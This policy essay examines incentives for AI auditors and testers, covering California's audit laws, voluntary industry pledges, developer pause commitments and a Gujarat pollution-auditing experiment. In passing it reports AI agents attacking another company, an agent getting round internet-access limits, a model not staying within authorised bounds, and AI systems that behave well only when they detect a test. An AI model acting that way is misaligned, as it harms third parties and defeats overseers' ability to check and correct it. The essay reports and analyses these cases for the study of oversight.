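California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires a state agency to work out by 2028 how to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. No developer has to hire one. If someone later sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit that followed the recognised standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

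This resembles a verification contract, since a developer pays for an audit and may collect a benefit later. But the benefit is uncertain because the law doesn't set how much weight a court should give the audit. An audit that found problems could also help a plaintiff, so a developer that expects a bad result has a reason not to order an audit.

The law also limits auditors to reasonable market rates. This is a sensible safeguard against disguised bribes, but it means the fee can't rise with the value of passing, as it could under a licence. If an audit costs $500,000 and a favourable report is worth $100 million in avoided damages, the audit would have to clear fewer than one in 200 unsafe systems to make bluffing unprofitable.

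The other law penalises bad auditors instead of developers. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only registered auditors may audit the controls that developers need to comply with state law. They may not audit their own work or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after a chance to correct the problem, and the state can refer it to the attorney general.

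An auditor that values its future business therefore has something to lose. But the definition may not cover voluntary tests of a model before release, since no state law requires them. The agency can investigate only after someone reports misconduct, so it depends on someone noticing a bad audit.

### Promises without a penalty

On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps stricter laws.

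Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to the idea, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Embedded evaluators could have months with a model instead of days. If they could also read a company's records, they might find incidents such as the break-ins during Anthropic's tests, which the company overlooked for about three months.

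Neither pledge is a contract in the economists' sense until someone attaches consequences to what the evaluators find. A company that can end the evaluators' access at any time also has power over them, even if it doesn't pay them.

### Penalties that developers impose on themselves

A developer can also promise to penalise itself by stopping work if its tests go badly. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. This was a kind of refutation contract, because the company stood to lose time and revenue if it couldn't show its safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

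One reasonable argument for the change is that a company that stops while its rivals continue bears the whole cost and may not make the world any safer. But in the economic models, the penalty deters the expert because he can't rewrite the contract after signing it. A company that can withdraw its promise when keeping it becomes expensive is deterred much less.

OpenAI has stopped work without such a promise. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, it paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run of this type until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It paused more work in September after an agent got round limits on its internet access. That month it also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI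 shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These decisions probably cost far more than any state fine. If a new model would bring in $1 billion a month, a month's delay could cost up to that much, which is 1,000 times the maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois. Permission to release a product is therefore the most powerful reward a tester could control, but for now the developer controls it.

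The withheld release is also the clearest recent case of a test result counting against a developer's product. OpenAI ran the tests, judged the results and chose the consequence, so outsiders can't tell how bad a result has to be before the company acts. An outside tester with a fixed rule for release would remove that uncertainty, if the tester had no incentive to overlook failures.

### Who checks the tester

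A real tester may want to be hired again, whereas the economic models assume that the tester wants the truth. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a field experiment on pollution in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Gujarat already required many factories to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee, and the auditor sent a report to the state regulator. The four economists worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half of them, chosen at random, continued under the old system. For the others, the rules changed as follows:

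1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory couldn't choose a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
3. Independent engineers visited a random sample of the factories soon after the audit and measured the same pollutants again.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the re-checks.

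Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the re-checks showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

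The experiment shows that changing the auditors' incentives made their reports more accurate and changed what the factories did. The economists changed several things at once, so we can't tell exactly how much each one contributed.

The old system in Gujarat had the same basic weakness as the new AI laws. OpenAI, Illinois and California all rule out payments that depend on the result, but the developer still chooses the tester. Suppose a tester earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects to lose the next three years' work if she writes a critical report. Honesty would then cost her $3 million, even though no payment formally depends on her findings. If a re-check would expose a false report 20 per cent of the time, exposure would have to cost her more than $15 million for honesty to leave her better off on average. Losing her registration, and with it all her clients, might cost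 that much.

A tester who refuses payment still faces this pressure, because she needs access to the developer's next model. None of this is evidence that AI testers falsify results. Some are non-profits whose reputation depends on finding problems, and they may behave better than Gujarat's auditors did.

Random re-checks could work for AI when failures are fairly common. Suppose a tester reports a failure rate of 1 per cent and the true rate is 5 per cent. A second team that runs 200 new prompts has a more than 90 per cent chance of seeing six or more failures. If the report were correct, that chance would be less than 2 per cent. If both rates were 100 times lower, the team would need about 20,000 prompts to detect the difference as reliably. It would also need the same version of the model. California's rule that auditors keep their supporting documents for ten years would help, but the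 law doesn't require developers to keep the model available.

Re-checks can catch a dishonest tester, but they may miss a deceptive AI system that can recognise tests. In Gujarat, the second team could expose a false report by taking its own pollution measurements. An AI system that behaves well whenever it detects a test may do so for the second team too, and the two reports will then agree.

The economists in Gujarat also had a clear standard, because the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant. AI testers seldom have an agreed pass mark, and two honest testers can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Assigning testers at random would also be harder, because few organisations have the skills to test the most advanced models. But even with only three qualified testers, a random draw would stop the developer from picking the most lenient one.

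Gujarat's regulator could order a factory to close, so factories had reason to fear an accurate report. Brundage and colleagues recommend several of the same reforms to auditors' incentives, including standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, new ways of paying auditors, and a body that audits the auditors. But unless a regulator or customer acts on auditors' findings, better reports may not change what developers do.

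Paying testers for accuracy could conflict with the new laws. Illinois prohibits a developer from making an auditor's pay depend on the audit's results. A bonus from a public fund for findings that a re-check confirms seems compatible with that rule, because the developer wouldn't be paying it and the auditor could earn it whether or not the findings favoured the developer.
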